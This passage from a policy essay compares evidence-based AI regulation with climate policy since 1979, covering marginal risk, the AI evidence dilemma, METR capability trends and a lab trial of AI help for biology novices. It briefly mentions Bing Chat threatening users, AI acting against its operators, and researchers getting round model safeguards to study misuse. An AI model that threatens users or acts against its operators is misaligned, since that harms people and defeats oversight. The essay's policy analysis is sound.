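They thought that much more powerful and risky models were likely in the near future and wanted an early-warning system as soon as possible, with laboratory tests before release and reports of misuse afterwards. Their most useful proposal was a blueprint that would match possible findings, such as a specific dangerous ability, with policy responses. This would turn a call for more research into a plan for acting on the results. People who disagree about whether AI will make large cyberattacks more likely could still agree on what to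 do if it does.

#### Marginal risk

Bommasani and colleagues want researchers to measure marginal risk against "existing technologies like internet search engines". Suppose that 4% of people who try to make a certain poison succeed with a search engine and 6% succeed with a chatbot. The chatbot's marginal risk is two percentage points. Attributing all six points to the chatbot would make its contribution look three times as large as it is, and banning it would only lower the success rate to 4%. Controls on the ingredients might reduce the risk from both tools, which is why Lofgren and Eshoo preferred to regulate physical tools.

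The venture capitalist Martin Casado argues that governments should not depart from existing regulation until they understand AI's marginal risks. In the post that Casper and colleagues quote, he adds that discussion of these risks still rests on "research questions and hypotheticals". He is right that a new law should address something that old laws miss. But his condition applies to reporting requirements as well as bans, so a government would have to understand the marginal risks before it could require companies to report the information needed to understand them.

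The answer also depends on the baseline. If each new chatbot is compared with last year's chatbot instead of a search engine, five releases in a row could each add two percentage points to the success rate and look harmless, even as the rate rose from 4% to 14%. Some dangers, such as an AI system acting against its own operators, have no counterpart in older technology, so they would all count as marginal risk. For models that nobody has built yet, any figure for marginal risk will be partly speculation, as Casper and colleagues point out.

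#### Probabilities without a track record

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor raise a more basic difficulty in their 2024 book *AI Snake Oil*. They write that estimating the probability of catastrophe from artificial general intelligence (AGI), a hypothetical system about as capable as people at most tasks, "is not meaningful", because "we have no past data to calibrate our predictions". According to Casper and colleagues, Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that policymakers should avoid committing themselves based on such estimates.

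Nobody can check an estimated probability of an AI catastrophe the way a weather forecaster can check a 30% chance of rain, by seeing whether it rained on about 30% of the hundreds of days given that forecast. This matters because the possible loss is so large. If a rule would prevent a catastrophe that kills a billion people, even a one-in-a-million probability of that catastrophe means the rule saves a thousand lives on average, so anyone free to choose the probability can justify almost any rule.

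In 1979 Charney's panel could estimate a range for the warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide, which no one had ever observed, because it had physics to work from. AI researchers have no comparable theory of what a larger model will be able to do, so Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is stronger for AI than it would have been for climate. But it also applies to anyone who is confident that the probability is low. A government that can't estimate the probability has to decide on other grounds, such as what would be lost by adopting a measure if the danger proved small, or it can set out in advance what it will do if particular abilities appear, as in the blueprint.

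#### The second article

In July 2025 the seventeen people who wrote *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy* published a second article with three others, in *Science*. It gave policymakers much more to do while the evidence was thin than the first article had. They wrote that policymakers "should not remain idle" and should use policy to speed up the production of evidence.

The twenty authors also warned that their own slogan, evidence-based policy, had at times been used to justify inaction. The tobacco industry used inconclusive studies to exaggerate uncertainty, and fossil fuel companies misled the public even though their internal reports anticipated severe harm.

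Their proposals would make companies release more of what they know:

- Governments would encourage tests before release, with outside testers as well as the company's own staff. The testers would disclose who paid them and how much time and access they had.
- Major companies would have to tell the public, and not only governments, more about their safety practices.
- Agencies would collect reports of harm after release, as a US agency already does for cyberattacks.
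- Researchers who look for flaws in good faith would get legal protection. To measure misuse, they often have to get round a model's safeguards, which breaks the company's terms of service and can lead to a ban or a lawsuit.

The paper also took a broad view of evidence. It noted that evidence in health policy usually means controlled trials or observational data, while economic policymakers also use theory and forecasts. If forecasts count, there can be enough evidence to act on a danger before it has hurt anyone. But the paper did not specify which kind of evidence AI policy should require, or how much. It also left to future work the rules for matching findings with responses, which had been the fourth milestone of the 2024 article.

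#### Where they differ

These authors and politicians are often grouped together because they all ask for evidence, but they set very different bars.

| | What the evidence must show | Could anyone obtain it before a disaster? |
|---|---|---|
| NetChoice | That the misuse has already happened | No |
| Lofgren | That the danger is demonstrable and that reliable tests for it exist | Yes for the tests; for the danger, only if experiments count |
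| Newsom | How AI abilities are developing and which systems are dangerous | Yes |
| Casado | How much AI adds to the risks of existing computer systems | Partly, for models that already exist |
| Narayanan and Kapoor | A record against which to check any probability | No, if the event has no precedent |
| Bommasani and colleagues | A risk that meets a "high evidentiary standard", for highly committal policy only | Unclear, because they define neither term |

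People who argue from the evidence also disagree about which harms have been proven. Lofgren treated discrimination by AI systems as a proven harm that SB 1047 wrongly neglected. But Casper and colleagues quote Jacob Helberg, an adviser at a Stanford University centre on geopolitics and technology, who called action on AI discrimination "a solution in search of a problem".

### What a high bar can miss

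Casper and colleagues object to acting only on existing evidence about AI, not to evidence itself. They argue that this evidence is biased in ways that make some dangers look smaller than they are, so a government that relies on it alone will systematically neglect those dangers.

One bias comes from what companies disclose. Microsoft released Bing Chat, an AI assistant for searching the web, in February 2023, and it sometimes became aggressive and threatened users. The company fixed the problem but never published a report on the cause. Casper and colleagues also quote legal advice warning companies against writing down the dangers of their products, because an opposing lawyer could show the documents to a jury. A company that follows this advice may produce no evidence of a danger its engineers have noticed.

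Evidence is also skewed toward harms that are easy to measure. Developers can relatively easily train a language model not to make openly hostile statements about a group of people and check the result. The same model may still associate the group with worse jobs or character traits, which is harder to detect. Many AI researchers rely on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions, but one review found that many benchmarks intended to measure harmlessness mostly measured a model's general capability. A government that relied on those scores could mistake a more capable model for a safer one.

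Harms that have never happened before have left no record. The space shuttle *Challenger* flew nine successful missions before it exploded in 1986, and according to Casper and colleagues those successes led engineers to neglect safety warnings. In their account, though, the warnings were evidence of the danger, and the engineers gave them less weight than the record of past flights. The example is therefore a better argument for accepting more kinds of evidence than for acting without any.

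The value of a clean record depends on how likely people were to notice a problem. Suppose a government initially thinks a model has an even chance of being dangerous, and its testers never raise false alarms. If the testers would catch a real danger 90% of the time, finding nothing lowers the chance that the model is dangerous to about 9%. If they would catch it only 20% of the time, finding nothing lowers the chance to about 44%. "No evidence of harm" could describe either situation, so anyone who relies on that claim should be able to say who looked, how they looked, and what they would have found.

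Casper and colleagues also question who does the research. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta were among the twenty organisations with the most papers at NeurIPS 2023, a leading AI research conference. A study they cite found that a large majority of academic computer scientists had at some point worked for or received money from large technology companies. In a sample of 100 influential papers from 2008 to 2019, performance appeared as a value far more often than users' rights or ethical principles. A field with these interests may be more inclined to study AI's capabilities than the people it harms.

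Evidence from AI companies doesn't always favour the companies. Some of Wiener's best evidence for SB 1047 came from OpenAI and Anthropic, although they may also benefit from a reputation for building powerful systems.

The most damaging criticism of the 2024 article is that its four milestones don't make clear when the wait for evidence would end. Besides the blueprint, the article called for a taxonomy of risks, research on the marginal risk of each, and a taxonomy of possible policies. Casper and colleagues find these "extremely easy to agree with" but too vague for anyone to know when they have been achieved. Some had arguably been achieved already, since other researchers had published a large catalogue of AI risks before the article appeared.

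### The same words about tobacco, climate and AI

Casper and colleagues show how old the argument is by printing three quotations with the subjects blanked out and inviting readers to guess which is about AI. One is from a cancer doctor who told Congress in 1965 to take no action on tobacco without "reasonably positive evidence". Another is from the physicist Fred Singer, who wrote in 1990 that the science of global warming was "too uncertain to justify drastic action at this time". The third is from the letter that Lofgren and other representatives sent to Newsom in 2024.

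The resemblance is real and should make readers cautious about accepting such sentences on their own, but readers can infer little from it about anyone's purpose. In 1979 the JASON group gave advice much like Singer's, although its leader wanted carbon taxes. The position these sentences describe is also sometimes correct.

The cases differ in how well each statement fitted the evidence of the time. The US Surgeon General had concluded in 1964 that smoking causes lung cancer in men, so the positive evidence the doctor asked for a year later already existed. In 1979, nobody had yet detected the warming that JASON forecast.

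The blanks also change the meaning of the AI quotation. With the subject removed, Lofgren and her colleagues appear to say that current evidence counts against regulating AI at all. A nearly identical passage in Lofgren's own letter of 7 August is only about whether the risks of releasing models openly justify restricting their release. She cited a federal agency that had gathered public comments on the question and advised the government not to restrict open models yet, but to monitor them in case risks appeared. A reader may disagree with that advice, but a recent official review is a better basis for a claim about current evidence than the tobacco comparison suggests.

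Casper and colleagues themselves warn against "jumping to conclusions from quotes out of context". The disagreement was not entirely hostile, since they thank Bommasani and Dawn Song, two of the authors they criticise most, for discussions of their paper.

Those authors later changed their position in ways that address some of the criticism. The *Science* article proposes specific measures, whereas the 2024 article mostly offered priorities, and it lists its authors' ties to companies including Meta, Databricks and World Labs. Bommasani, in *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025), also cites the critique. The objection about milestones still stands, because neither article identifies a finding that would justify a restrictive law.

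### Who gives regulators evidence

If businesses ask for evidence-based rules, it is reasonable to look at how much evidence they supply. For *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Sarah Tran and three colleagues at the University of Washington chose 40 proposed rules and requests for information about AI from ten US agencies, and obtained 13,698 public comments on them. They kept 2,664 after removing short submissions, near-identical campaign letters and files without usable text.

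The researchers used a language model to extract the citations from each comment. In a test on comments they had marked up by hand, about four in five of the extracted citations were correct, and the model missed 10% to 19% of the citations, depending on their form. The researchers sorted about 26,500 citations into research articles, legal sources, government documents and websites. They then compared types of commenter using a statistical model that adjusted for comment length and for organisations that commented more than once.

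A business comment of typical length had about four citations. Comments of the same length from universities, civil society groups and government bodies had more than twice as many, and those from trade associations had about 1.7 times as many. The gap was widest for research articles, which universities cited at about eight times the rate of businesses, government bodies at more than five times and civil society groups at more than three times. Trade associations did not differ reliably from businesses in how often they cited research, but they cited legal sources at more than three times the rate of businesses. Individuals were the only group that cited less than businesses.

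Of the research works that universities cited, 40% came from their own institution, compared with about 16% for businesses. Tran's team writes in its discussion that businesses most often refer to their own research, which does not match these figures. However, when businesses did cite their own research, 64% of it had not yet been peer reviewed, compared with 38.5% for universities. That comparison rests on only 117 citations by businesses, and the researchers present it as something to study further. Across all commenters, about 42% of research citations were to papers that had not been peer reviewed, with no reliable difference between the groups.

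Citing one's own material, including websites, was common everywhere, but 38 of the 779 commenters in this part of the study made 55% of these citations. The 38 were thirteen civil society groups, ten businesses, nine universities and six trade associations.

Tran's team writes that the low number of citations from businesses "conflicts deeply" with their calls for evidence-based policy, which the team describes as a potential delay tactic. The low count is evidence against the idea that companies overwhelm regulators with technical literature, at least through public comments. It doesn't show that businesses were trying to delay rules, because the researchers did not record whether a comment supported or opposed a rule, or whether the businesses that cited little were the ones that had asked for a high standard of evidence.

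Counting citations also misses some of the evidence that businesses are best placed to give. The team excluded reports attached to comments, and a company that described its own unpublished tests would not have cited anything. More than half of the citations were to websites, a category that ranges from technical reports to company blog posts. When a company's comment left out a test, the researchers could not tell whether anyone had run it or, if so, whether the result was reassuring or alarming.

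## Whether research can answer in time: climate since 1979

In 1980 Schelling's panel advised waiting because it expected people to learn about carbon dioxide faster than the problem would develop. Whether that forecast was right depends on what people were supposed to learn. Scientists took about twenty years to show that the planet was warming and that people were probably the main cause, and about forty to narrow the estimate of how much the planet would warm if carbon dioxide doubled.

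### Estimates of climate sensitivity, 1979 to 2024

The more realistic models Charney's panel reviewed in 1979 gave a climate sensitivity of 2 to 3.5°C, according to the conclusions the National Academy of Sciences reprinted in 1983. The panel widened this range to allow for error, and the IPCC kept the wider range almost unchanged for more than thirty years.

| Assessment | Range | Best estimate |
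|---|---|---|
| Charney panel, 1979 | 1.5 to 4.5°C | 3°C |
| IPCC, 1990 | 1.5 to 4.5°C | 2.5°C |
| IPCC, 1995 | 1.5 to 4.5°C | 2.5°C |
| IPCC, 2001 | 1.5 to 4.5°C | None |
| IPCC, 2007 | 2 to 4.5°C | 3°C |
| IPCC, 2013 | 1.5 to 4.5°C | None |
| IPCC, 2021 | 2.5 to 4°C | 3°C |

Research made some progress even though the numbers did not change. Charney's panel attached no probability to its range, whereas the IPCC calls its more recent ranges "likely", meaning that it judged there was at least a two-in-three chance that the true value lay inside. Even so, a minister who followed only the range would have seen no change between 1979 and 2001, a slightly narrower range in 2007, and the original range again in 2013.

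Estimates published since 2021 still disagree. In 2023 James Hansen and colleagues argued, mainly from the temperature difference between ice ages and warm periods, that climate sensitivity is 4.8°C, give or take 1.2°C. That figure is well above the IPCC's likely range, and most specialists have not adopted it. In 2024 Vincent Cooper and colleagues also used the last ice age but corrected for how its ice sheets changed the pattern of cooling. They combined the result with other evidence and put the likely range at 2.4 to 3.5°C.

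The scientists who worked on the physics did not promise quick results. In their 1982 review, Smagorinsky and his colleagues recommended ocean research but warned that "complete success is unlikely to come quickly". They also thought it was too early to draw any conclusion about how clouds affect climate sensitivity. Smagorinsky said the review was partly "disappointing" to him and his colleagues because large uncertainties remained about the timing, size and location of climate changes.

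### Why the range narrowed slowly

Much of the uncertainty about climate sensitivity came from clouds. Low clouds cool the Earth by reflecting sunlight, and high clouds warm it by trapping heat, so whether changes in clouds add to warming or reduce it depends on which kinds increase or decrease. Individual clouds are much smaller than the blocks of air into which a global model divides the atmosphere, so modellers have to approximate them. Research groups did this in different ways and got different sensitivities. In the improved models prepared for the 2021 IPCC report, the sensitivity ranged from 1.8 to 5.6°C, a wider spread than in the previous generation.

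Scientists could not work out how sensitive the climate is from temperature records alone either. The oceans delay part of the warming, and airborne particles from industry offset another part by reflecting sunlight, though nobody knows exactly how much. Modest warming could therefore mean that the climate is not very sensitive, or that it is sensitive but the oceans and particles have masked the effect.

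There is also a mathematical reason. If nothing else changed, doubling carbon dioxide would warm the surface by about 1.2°C. But warmer air holds more water vapour, which traps more heat, and melting snow and ice leave darker ground that absorbs more sunlight. These responses are called feedbacks. If they add a fraction *f* of the final warming, then

warming = 1.2 + *f* × warming, which gives warming = 1.2 / (1 − *f*).

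With *f* at 0.65, the warming is about 3.4°C. If the true value is 0.1 lower, the warming falls by less than 0.8°C, to about 2.7°C, but if it is 0.1 higher, the warming rises by almost 1.4°C, to about 4.8°C. Symmetric uncertainty about the feedbacks therefore produces skewed uncertainty about the temperature, with a long tail of high values.

Gerard Roe and Marcia Baker, geophysicists at the University of Washington, used this to argue in *Why Is Climate Sensitivity So Unpredictable?* (2007) that better knowledge of the feedbacks would do little to reduce the probability of large warming. If estimates of *f* follow a bell curve around 0.65 with a standard deviation, or typical error, of 0.2, the chance of warming between 4.5 and 8°C is about 18%. Halving the typical error to 0.1, which might take decades of research, would leave that chance at about 18%. The main effect would be to rule out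 warming above 8°C.

Halving the error once more, to 0.05, would cut the chance to about 5%, so the barrier is not permanent. Researchers can also avoid it by using evidence that does not depend on adding up feedbacks. In 2020 Steven Sherwood and colleagues combined studies of individual feedbacks with the temperature record since the nineteenth century and evidence from ancient climates. A sensitivity of 5°C has to fit all three kinds of evidence, and it fits some of them badly. The team estimated a likely range of 2.6 to 3.9°C, and the IPCC relied heavily on the same approach in 2021.

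### How long learning takes

*Bayesian Learning, Growth, and Pollution* (1999), by the economists David Kelly and Charles Kolstad, estimated how long a government would take to learn how strongly greenhouse gases warm the planet. In their model, the government chooses emissions, observes the global temperature each year and revises its belief. Natural variation in temperature from year to year obscures the effect of the gases. On average, the government took more than 90 years to learn the answer with confidence. Cutting emissions slowed the learning, because a smaller increase in greenhouse gases produces a weaker signal.

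The government in this model learns only from the global temperature, whereas real scientists also have satellites, ocean measurements and ice cores. Scientists halved Charney's range in forty years, which suggests that Kelly and Kolstad were too pessimistic about the pace. But they identified a real problem with waiting for the climate record to settle the matter, since the signal is clearest when emissions are highest.

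Research can also make an estimate worse for a time. Michael Oppenheimer, Brian O'Neill and Mort Webster call this "negative learning" in a 2008 paper of that name. One of their examples is the ozone layer. In the early 1980s, improved chemical models lowered estimates of how much ozone would be lost to chlorofluorocarbons, the gases then used in spray cans and refrigerators. In 1985 British scientists reported a severe seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica. The models had left out reactions on the surfaces of cloud particles in the very cold polar air. Oppenheimer and his co-authors simulated a government that learns about the climate in this way, and found that it could make seriously wrong decisions at a large cost to society.

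Estimates of climate sensitivity have had milder episodes of the same kind. In 1983 the Nierenberg committee thought the lower part of Charney's range more probable, but later assessments returned to 3°C. In 2013 the IPCC lowered the bottom of its range, partly because the surface had warmed slowly since about 1998 and studies based on that record gave low sensitivities. Researchers later showed that the recent pattern of ocean temperatures had made the climate look less sensitive than it was. If a government had promised in 1983 to study the problem for thirty years and then act on the newest range, that range would have been no narrower than the one it started with.

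### What research did settle

In the 1970s, temperature records going back to the 1880s showed no definite trend, and human-caused warming was still a largely theoretical idea, according to the National Academies' *Building the Foundation of Climate Science* (2025). In 1990, the IPCC wrote that scientists were unlikely to detect a stronger greenhouse effect beyond doubt for a decade or more. Five years later, it judged that the balance of evidence suggested "a discernible human influence" on the climate.

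To test whether people were causing the warming, scientists compared its pattern with what different causes would produce. A brighter sun would warm the atmosphere at every height, whereas greenhouse gases warm the lower atmosphere but cool the stratosphere above it. Measurements matched the greenhouse pattern. In 2001, a National Academies review requested by President George W. Bush concluded that temperatures were rising and that the changes were "likely mostly due to human activities", although natural variation might account for a significant part. By 2010 the Academies had dropped most of that reservation and reported that climate change "is caused largely by human activities".

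Schelling's panel was close to right on this question. While a gradual response was still possible, scientists became fairly sure that people were warming the planet.

Some of the 1983 forecasts also held up well. The air contained about 343 parts per million of carbon dioxide that year and contains about 428 now. If it keeps rising by about 2.5 parts per million a year, it will reach roughly 540 in 2070. Nordhaus and Yohe projected 600 in their average case, which is much closer than the older forecasts of a doubling by 2035. Revelle forecast 70 cm of sea-level rise in a century, which is within the 28 to 101 cm that the IPCC projected in 2021 for the end of this century, depending mostly on emissions. Among the committee's main forecasts, its lower estimate of climate sensitivity was the most clearly wrong.

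Seidel and Keyes at the EPA expected more than 5°C of warming by 2100. The United Nations Environment Programme now expects about 2.8°C this century under current policies. Part of the difference is due to policies and cheaper technology that the EPA could not have known about, so it is not all forecasting error.

### Which questions mattered to the decision

The unsettled part of climate sensitivity mattered a great deal for how far emissions had to fall. Suppose a government in 1983 had wanted to keep the eventual warming from carbon dioxide to 2°C above the pre-industrial level. Using 278 parts per million as the starting point, and assuming the concentration then stayed constant, it could have allowed the following:

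| Climate sensitivity | Concentration that eventually gives 2°C | When the air reaches it |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5°C | About 700 parts per million | Next century, at the recent rate |
| 3°C | About 440 | Around 2031 |
| 4.5°C | About 380 | Around 2005 |

If climate sensitivity had been 1.5°C, rapid emissions cuts in the 1980s would have been an expensive mistake, and a government that knew this could have acted more slowly. Research that distinguished 1.5°C from 4.5°C would therefore have been very valuable. But the IPCC did not lower the top of its likely range below 4.5°C until 2021. If sensitivity had been 4.5°C, the answer would have been most urgent, and research would have come too late, because atmospheric carbon dioxide had passed the level that mattered in that case about sixteen years earlier.

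A first, modest cut in emissions did not depend on knowing where in Charney's range the climate's sensitivity lay, because even the lowest value only postponed the date by which emissions had to fall. A cautious government in 1983 needed to know whether a small carbon tax or an efficiency standard was worth its cost, and a sensitivity of 2.5°C instead of 3.5°C would rarely have changed the answer.

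Engineers and manufacturers, not climate researchers, produced the affordable substitute for fossil fuels that was missing in 1983. They brought down the price of solar panels over several decades, helped by public research money and by governments that subsidised early buyers. By 2019 wind and solar were the cheapest source of electricity in most places, as John Christensen of the UNEP DTU Partnership said that year (UNEP, 2019). Solar capacity has grown seven times as fast as forecasters expected since the Paris Agreement of 2015, according to ETV Bharat's *World Must Cut Greenhouse Gas Emissions 45% By 2035* (2026), a news report on UNEP's latest assessment.

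Governments also learned which measures work by trying them. Seidel and Keyes thought no reasonable measure would make a significant difference, and in 1983 there was almost no experience to test that against. UNEP's latest assessment draws on evaluations of more than 220 policies. ETV Bharat reports that measures in the electricity sector cut emissions by 9% on average, and that carbon taxes and emissions trading cut them by 5 to 13% in the periods studied. These effects are useful but limited, and they are concentrated in particular countries and sectors. Nobody could have measured them if every government had waited to find out whether such policies work before adopting them.

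### What delay did to the size of the cuts

Because total emissions largely determine the warming, any temperature limit implies an emissions budget. If emissions start at *E* tonnes a year and fall by the same fraction *r* each year, they will total roughly *E* / *r*. To stay within a budget *B*, the yearly cut must be about *E* / *B*. If emissions stay level, each year of delay raises the required cut by more than the year before did. With emissions of 40 billion tonnes a year and 1,000 billion left in the budget, the cut is 4% a year. After ten more years at the same level, only 600 billion are left and the cut is 6.7% a year. After twenty years, it is 20%.

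For example, UNEP calculated in 2019 what countries would have had to do if they had begun serious cuts in 2010. The news site Dialogue Earth reported the result.

| Cuts begin | Yearly cut for 2°C | Yearly cut for 1.5°C |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 0.7% | 3.3% |
| 2020 | 2.7% | 7.6% |
| 2024 | 4% | 7.5% |

The last row comes from the key messages UNEP (2024) issued with its report that year. UNEP counted those cuts up to 2035 instead of 2030 and used updated scenarios, so the rows are only roughly comparable. The longer period helps explain why the figure for 1.5°C hardly changed, but the figure for 2°C still rose almost sixfold in fourteen years. The UNEP Copenhagen Climate Centre's *Nations must close huge emissions gap in new climate pledges* states that the required cuts grow with every year of delay.

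Calls for more climate research cannot explain most of that increase. By 2010 the National Academies had settled whether people were causing the warming, and cuts of less than 1% a year would still have met a 2°C limit. In 1977 Revelle's panel concluded that the threat of more than 6°C of warming would curb the growth of fossil fuel use long before such warming arrived, according to Nierenberg and colleagues. Instead, global greenhouse gas emissions grew by an average of 1.7% a year from 1990 to 2015 and by 0.8% a year after that, as Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026) reports from the newest assessment.

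UNEP published that assessment, *The Point of Return*, in October 2026. It no longer includes a path that keeps warming below 1.5°C throughout or exceeds it only slightly. In the best case it considers, warming peaks at 1.7 to 1.8°C around mid-century and has about an even chance of returning to 1.5°C by 2100. This requires emissions to fall by an average of 5.7% a year between 2025 and 2035.

The figure is lower than the 7.5% of 2024 because it comes from an easier target, so the drop isn't evidence of progress. Rogelj (2026), a climate scientist at Imperial College London who helped write the assessment, points out that the gap between pledges and targets shrank because "the benchmark has worsened". Earlier paths to 1.5°C peaked at about 1.6°C. It is fairer to compare the new figure with the roughly 5% a year in the paths from the IPCC's previous round of reports, which led to a lower peak.

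The average also understates the later cuts. UNEP's path requires emissions 18% below the 2025 level by 2030, 45% below by 2035 and 69% below by 2040. That means cutting emissions by about 4% a year at first, nearly 8% a year in the early 2030s and about 11% a year in the late 2030s. The path also assumes that people will remove some 320 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air this century and store it permanently, which UNEP considers uncertain. Current national pledges, if fully carried out, would lower emissions by only 11 to 15% by 2035.

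The extra warming from further delay is simpler to estimate. Every five years of carbon dioxide emissions at the current level add about 0.1°C to peak warming, according to *New UN report lays out emissions cuts needed for return to 1.5°C* (2026) from IIASA, an Austrian research institute whose staff contributed to the assessment. If the world postpones a whole programme of cuts by five years and then carries it out at the planned pace, it emits five extra years' worth at the starting level, which adds about 0.1°C. A delay by one country adds only that country's share. A five-year study could still be worth the extra warming if it led to a much better programme, but its supporters would have to say what they expected it to find.

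## Whether evidence can arrive in time: AI and the evidence dilemma

Climate scientists needed forty years to narrow their estimate of climate sensitivity, but the quantity itself did not change while they worked. AI researchers can finish an experiment in a summer. By the time they publish it, though, developers have usually released newer systems.

### The dilemma in the two international reports

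At the Bletchley Park summit in 2023, governments agreed to support a shared assessment of the science, which Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, later chaired. In the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio (2025) described the evidence dilemma on behalf of 96 experts, writing that policymakers would often have to weigh the benefits and risks of new AI systems without much scientific evidence. Early measures might prove "ineffective or unnecessary", but waiting for stronger evidence could leave society unprepared, or even make it impossible to reduce the danger if AI abilities advanced suddenly.

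In the February 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues reworded both sides of the dilemma. They warn that early measures could be harmful and become entrenched, a stronger objection than calling them unnecessary. Their summary describes the alternative as waiting for "conclusive data", although a later chapter keeps the phrase "stronger evidence". The choice of phrase matters when someone quotes the dilemma, because few people who call for more AI research demand conclusive proof, and waiting for proof is easier to argue against than waiting for one good trial.

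The first edition also dated quickly. Writing ended on 5 December 2024. Before the report was published in January, OpenAI released early test results for a model called o3, which beat every earlier model on several hard tests of programming and reasoning. Bengio added a note calling one result a breakthrough that he and many other experts had until recently thought out of reach. The test scores could not show whether o3 would harm anyone, and Bengio wrote that there was no evidence yet about its effects in the real world.

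By October 2025 the team had published an interim update because its members thought the field was moving too fast for one report a year, according to Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio* (2026).

### Why the evidence is slow

The 2025 edition attributed the dilemma to the speed and unpredictability of AI progress. The 2026 edition explains it more fully, listing ten challenges in four groups. Two of the groups, information that only developers hold and gaps in scientific understanding, create the dilemma. The other two, market failures and slow institutions, make it worse and would remain a problem even if the evidence were good.

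The scientific gaps begin with training. Developers may train a model to predict the next word in a text, which only partly matches their goal of accurate and helpful answers. Researchers often can't trace how a given input led to a given output. Tests before release also miss problems. In one study cited by Bengio and colleagues, language models adjusted to sound warmer became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as giving unsafe medical advice. Their benchmark scores stayed close to those of the more reliable versions, so a regulator who checked only the scores would have missed the problem.

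Developers know what data they used, what went wrong during training and how their models did on internal tests, and they keep much of this to themselves, partly for legitimate reasons such as protecting trade secrets and security. Outsiders can't easily reproduce the work, because the cost of training a leading model has grown about 3.5-fold a year since 2020 and would pass $1 billion by 2027 at that rate. Leading companies also have internal systems that are more capable than anything the public can use. The Next Web (2026) reports that a United Nations scientific panel found in July 2026 that the companies that build AI still carry out many of its safety assessments.

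More research can narrow the scientific gaps, but it does much less about undisclosed information, which a company has to release or a government has to demand. If only company records can answer a question, someone who proposes to wait for university research on it may wait a long time, however well the universities are funded.

Competition and slow institutions can hinder action even after evidence exists. A company that delays a release for extra tests may lose customers to a less careful rival. Victims may struggle to trace a harm to one design decision, so the company responsible may not pay for it. Governments take years to pass major laws, and an AI system built in one country can do harm in another.

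### Citing the dilemma for different policies

Bengio and his co-authors don't recommend a particular policy in either edition, and the advisory panel nominated by governments and international organisations doesn't endorse one. People with different aims can therefore all cite the dilemma.

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which Newsom commissioned when he vetoed SB 1047, uses the evidence dilemma as a starting point for state policy. It treats gathering evidence as compatible with other measures, including some that would not regulate the industry directly, such as encouraging insurance. *A five step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap*, a post on the OECD's AI policy site, cites the dilemma to argue for better tests. When the UN panel restated the dilemma, António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, called on governments to act and warned that the cost of waiting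 keeps rising, according to Infostart's *Egyre több a megtévesztő magatartású AI, miközben küszöbön a nagy ugrás* (2026).

Someone who wants to wait can cite the evidence dilemma too. Anyone who calls the situation a dilemma concedes that the evidence would not normally be enough for a law, and a sceptic may answer that a government should then find better evidence. This is a fair reply to anyone who treats the word "dilemma" as permission to regulate, but it doesn't remove the risks of waiting.

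### The pace of AI, of studies and of laws

METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, measures progress by the length of the tasks a model can complete. It estimates how long skilled people need for a set of tasks, mostly in software, then finds the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR put this length at 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025. The half-hour that Bengio and colleagues gave for late 2025 is much shorter because they counted only tasks that AI agents complete reliably.

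Estimates of the pace differ. In the same publication, METR found that the length had doubled about every 89 days since 2024, compared with about every six and a half months since 2019. It later corrected its method, which lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%. The UK government's AI Security Institute estimated a doubling time of 4.2 months in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026), using METR's stricter measure of an 80% success rate. The UN panel gave a range of four to seven months, according to Infostart.

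Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines many benchmarks into one index. In September 2026 it reported that the best score had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. The best score was about 126 in March 2023, 150 in August 2025 and 167 in September 2026. Progress on this measure has been fast but fairly steady, with little sign of a sudden acceleration in 2026.

If the length of tasks that AI systems can handle doubles every *d* months, it will grow by a factor of 2^(*m*/*d*) during a project that takes *m* months. The table applies this formula to a laboratory trial, the international reports and a law, using both ends of the UN panel's range.

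| | Time taken | Growth if task length doubles every 7 months | Growth if it doubles every 4 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology trial, from first session to publication | Nearly 8 months | About 2 times | About 4 times |
| From one international report to the next | About a year | About 3 times | 8 times |
| California, from the outline of SB 1047 to the signing of a narrower law | 2 years | About 11 times | 64 times |

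The European Union's AI Act came into force more than three years after it was proposed, and companies had more time before most of its duties applied.

It is easy to read too much into these figures, because a model that can write a program eight times as long is not eight times as dangerous, and most of METR's tasks are tidier than real work. Some rules, such as a duty to report accidents, work as well for next year's models as for this year's, but a rule that singles out models by the computing power used to train them may not. Developers have learned to get better results by letting a trained model compute for longer before it answers, so, as Bengio and colleagues point out, a threshold based on training alone may miss capable systems. Lawmakers who chose such thresholds early ran into the problem that people who favour waiting had warned about.

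Researchers also have to keep replacing their tests. By May 2026, METR was warning that its estimates above 16 hours were unreliable because its tasks were too short for the newest models. Anyone who had planned to act when METR's estimate reached 40 hours, for example, would have needed longer tasks to know whether it had.

### A trial of AI help in a biology laboratory

One of the most common reasons given for more research is uncertainty about whether AI helps untrained people make biological weapons. Until 2026, most public evidence came from written tests, in which some models outscored experts. But written tests don't measure laboratory skill, and a beginner who can get a correct answer from a chatbot may still contaminate a sample.

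Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested this in a real laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. They recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with no more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. The companies' filters against dangerous requests were switched off.

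From 26 June to 22 August 2025, the participants worked alone in 39 sessions of four hours each. Their five tasks together imitated building a virus from its genetic sequence, with a harmless virus as the product. They received safety training but no instructions for the experiments, and they had to choose materials from a list that included useless ones. The staff who scored the samples did not know which group had produced them.

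The researchers had decided in advance to judge the result by how many people completed the three central tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) succeeded. The ratio of the first rate to the second is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are therefore consistent with AI cutting a beginner's chances by about three-quarters or more than doubling them.

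#### The smaller effects

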